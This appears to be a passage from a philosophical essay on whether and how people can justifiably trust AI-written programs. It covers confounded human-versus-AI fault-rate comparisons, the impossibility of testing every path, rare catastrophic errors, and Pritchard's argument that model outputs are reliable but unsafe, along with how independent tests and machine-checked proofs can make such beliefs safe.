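An AI's record is easier to interpret next to a human one, but only if the tasks are comparable. Suppose that an AI's changes are faulty 2% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, while the rates for people are 1% and 8%, so the AI is worse at both. If 90% of the AI's tasks are easy but only half of the people's are, the overall fault rate is 2.8% for the AI and 4.5% for people. Someone who compares only the overall rates will conclude that the AI writes better code.

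He and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. The company accepted both kinds at about the same rate, and neither needed more rounds of review. But the developers still chose which tasks to give AI, and may have chosen safer ones.

Other comparisons that He and colleagues cite had conflicting results. One found that code by AI agents in public projects had to be rewritten more often than other code. Another found that projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor developed faster, but their code became lastingly more complex. Neither study compared people and AI on the same tasks. *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, had developers extend code that others had written with or without AI help. They had no more trouble with the AI-assisted code. This is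 the fairest of the three comparisons, but the AI-assisted code was written by people working with an assistant, and the experiment measured how easily others could change the code, not how many faults or security holes it had.

Security needs a separate comparison. How often code fails in ordinary use and how hard it is to maintain are weak evidence of whether an attacker could break in, because attackers look for inputs that normal users would never enter.

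### Who understands the evidence

Computational reliabilism holds that a belief can be justified without an understanding of every step, but all four of its sources of reliability still depend on someone's understanding. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that experts choose the assumptions and decide which models are similar enough to compare. Regehr could test Claude's compiler without understanding it, but he had to know C well to spot the invalid test program and discard the repair based on it.

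This doesn't refute the theory, which was never the view that people could do without expertise altogether. The testers need to understand what the program should do and how their tests could give misleading results. They can understand both without knowing why the author wrote each line. However, a company can't replace its experts with a success rate, because it needs them to judge whether the rate still applies. Someone also has to be accountable for that judgement, which was Koskinen's concern.

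Most users couldn't judge the evidence even if they saw it. For them, Schmidt and Blatt recommend certification by independent bodies that follow public standards. Users could then rely on a program because a competent certifier had approved it, much as airline passengers rely on regulators. This works well for a product that many people use for years, but it's hard to see how it could work for a program that a model writes in a minute for one household.

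### Too many paths to test

John Symons and Jack Horner raised a more technical difficulty in "Software Intensive Science" (2014). Programs are full of conditional statements, which do one thing or another depending on the data. Each one can double the number of routes through the program, so 100 independent conditions allow 2¹⁰⁰ routes, or about 10³⁰. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 40 million billion years. Symons and Horner concluded that scientists can't characterise how errors are distributed in large software the way they can in a more traditional experiment.

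Part of the reason is that software can behave very differently on similar inputs. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and thirty tonnes, engineers can safely assume that it holds twenty. But the faulty version of the parcel function `band` was right at 250 and 600 grams and wrong for every weight from just above 250 grams to 500. Testing some routes through a program therefore gives little evidence about the others, unless an argument connects them.

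Durán and Formanek agree that nobody can test every route through a program, and they attribute to Symons and Horner the view that people can still trust software. Durán and Formanek look for reliability without checking each route. Verification can use mathematics to cover many routes at once, and a history of use can show which methods tend to work.

Random sampling is another answer to Symons and Horner's argument. The rule of three doesn't depend on how many routes a program has, so 3,000 correct bills picked at random from real use support the same bound on the failure rate whether the app has ten routes or 2¹⁰⁰. People can therefore still measure a modest failure rate for a fixed operational profile. The argument matters when the required failure rate is extremely low, or when the program starts to receive different inputs and follows routes that the sample never reached.

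### Rare errors that matter

All errors count equally in a rate of correct results, even an accurately measured one. Paul Humphreys objected that a single terrible error can be enough reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, although it hardly changes the rate. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

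An app that loses one cent on one bill in a thousand costs its users an average of a thousandth of a cent per bill. An app that wrongly takes $10,000 on one bill in a million fails a thousand times less often, but costs its users an average of one cent per bill, a thousand times as much.

Durán replies that such errors occur because one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, formal verification of the reused software would have shown that the number might not fit. People should therefore be ready to suspend or revise their judgement when an indicator proves weak, without waiting for the success rate to fall.

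That is good advice, but after any disaster, investigators can find a check that would have prevented it. The reply is useful only if people can say in advance which checks a program needs. Safety engineers try to do this by listing the harms a program could do and looking for ways each could happen. The owner of the bill-splitting app might ask what would happen if the number of people were zero, and find that `split` fails with an error before the app charges anyone.

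### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that language models are generally reliable but argues that this isn't enough to make them trustworthy. Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it couldn't easily have turned out otherwise. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, while someone hanging from the balcony for a thrill isn't, even if they hold on. Pritchard also imagines a parachute that is reliable, because it opens 99% of the time, but that nobody should trust, because a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump.

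The same distinction applies to beliefs. Suppose someone infers from the enormous odds against winning that their lottery ticket has lost. The belief is almost certainly true, but Pritchard denies that it is knowledge, since a few balls falling differently would have made it false without changing the odds. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know that the ticket has lost. The newspaper might conceivably have misprinted the numbers, but it takes care to prevent this, and its report depends on which numbers came up.

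Pritchard thinks that a model's answers are more like the unsafe parachute. Models sometimes invent facts and sources, and they can describe an image completely wrongly after changes that no person could see. Pritchard borrows the phrase "epistemic indifference" for what these errors reveal. A model usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate how an expert would respond, but it could easily have given an equally fluent false answer. On this view, a person who believes something only because a model said it doesn't know it, even when it's true.

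The parachute example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a 99% success rate is terrible for a parachute. Many people would happily use a parachute with the same kind of flaw if it failed once in ten billion jumps. Human programmers also often come close to making mistakes. A tired programmer could easily have typed `mid - 1` in `band`, so believing that a program is correct merely because a competent person wrote it can be unsafe too.

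A reliabilist can also reply that Pritchard is talking about knowledge, while computational reliabilism is mainly about justified belief. The owner of the app may be justified in using `split` without knowing that it's correct. A high probability that it's correct is good enough when an error would cost a few cents.

### Whether tests and proofs make the belief safe

Pritchard's argument is about a model's answers to questions, and a program is different in one respect. Once a model has written `split`, the text doesn't change, and on a working computer it will divide every bill correctly. But the model could easily have written the rounding version instead, and someone who trusts the model would have believed in that program just as firmly.

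Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a model's help if they combine its output with independent support. Tests can provide this support if they would have exposed the mistakes the model could easily have made. The rounding version is wrong whenever the total doesn't divide evenly. If about a third of three-person bills divide evenly, ten random bills will all do so, and miss the fault, only about once in 59,000 attempts. A belief based on passing those tests is fairly safe from this mistake. A belief in the correct version of `band` is unsafe if it rests on the seven parcel weights that the faulty version also handled correctly, because code with a common slip would have passed those tests too.

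Although tests have a small chance of missing a fault, their results resemble the newspaper more than the lottery odds, because they depend on the program in question. The tests would usually give different results for the correct version and the rounding one, whereas the model's success rate is the same whichever it has just written.

Tests that the model wrote itself give less protection. If the model had misread the task, it could easily have written tests that repeated the mistake, so a belief based on them is about as unsafe as one based on the model's word.

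A machine-checked proof gives the most protection against the model's mistakes. If the model had written the rounding version, a working proof checker would have rejected any attempt to prove that the shares always add up. As long as the trusted base works, the user's belief that the program meets its specification is safe however erratic the model is. But if the model also wrote the specification and the user never read it, the specification could easily have been too weak, and the proof wouldn't make the user's belief that the program does what they want safe.
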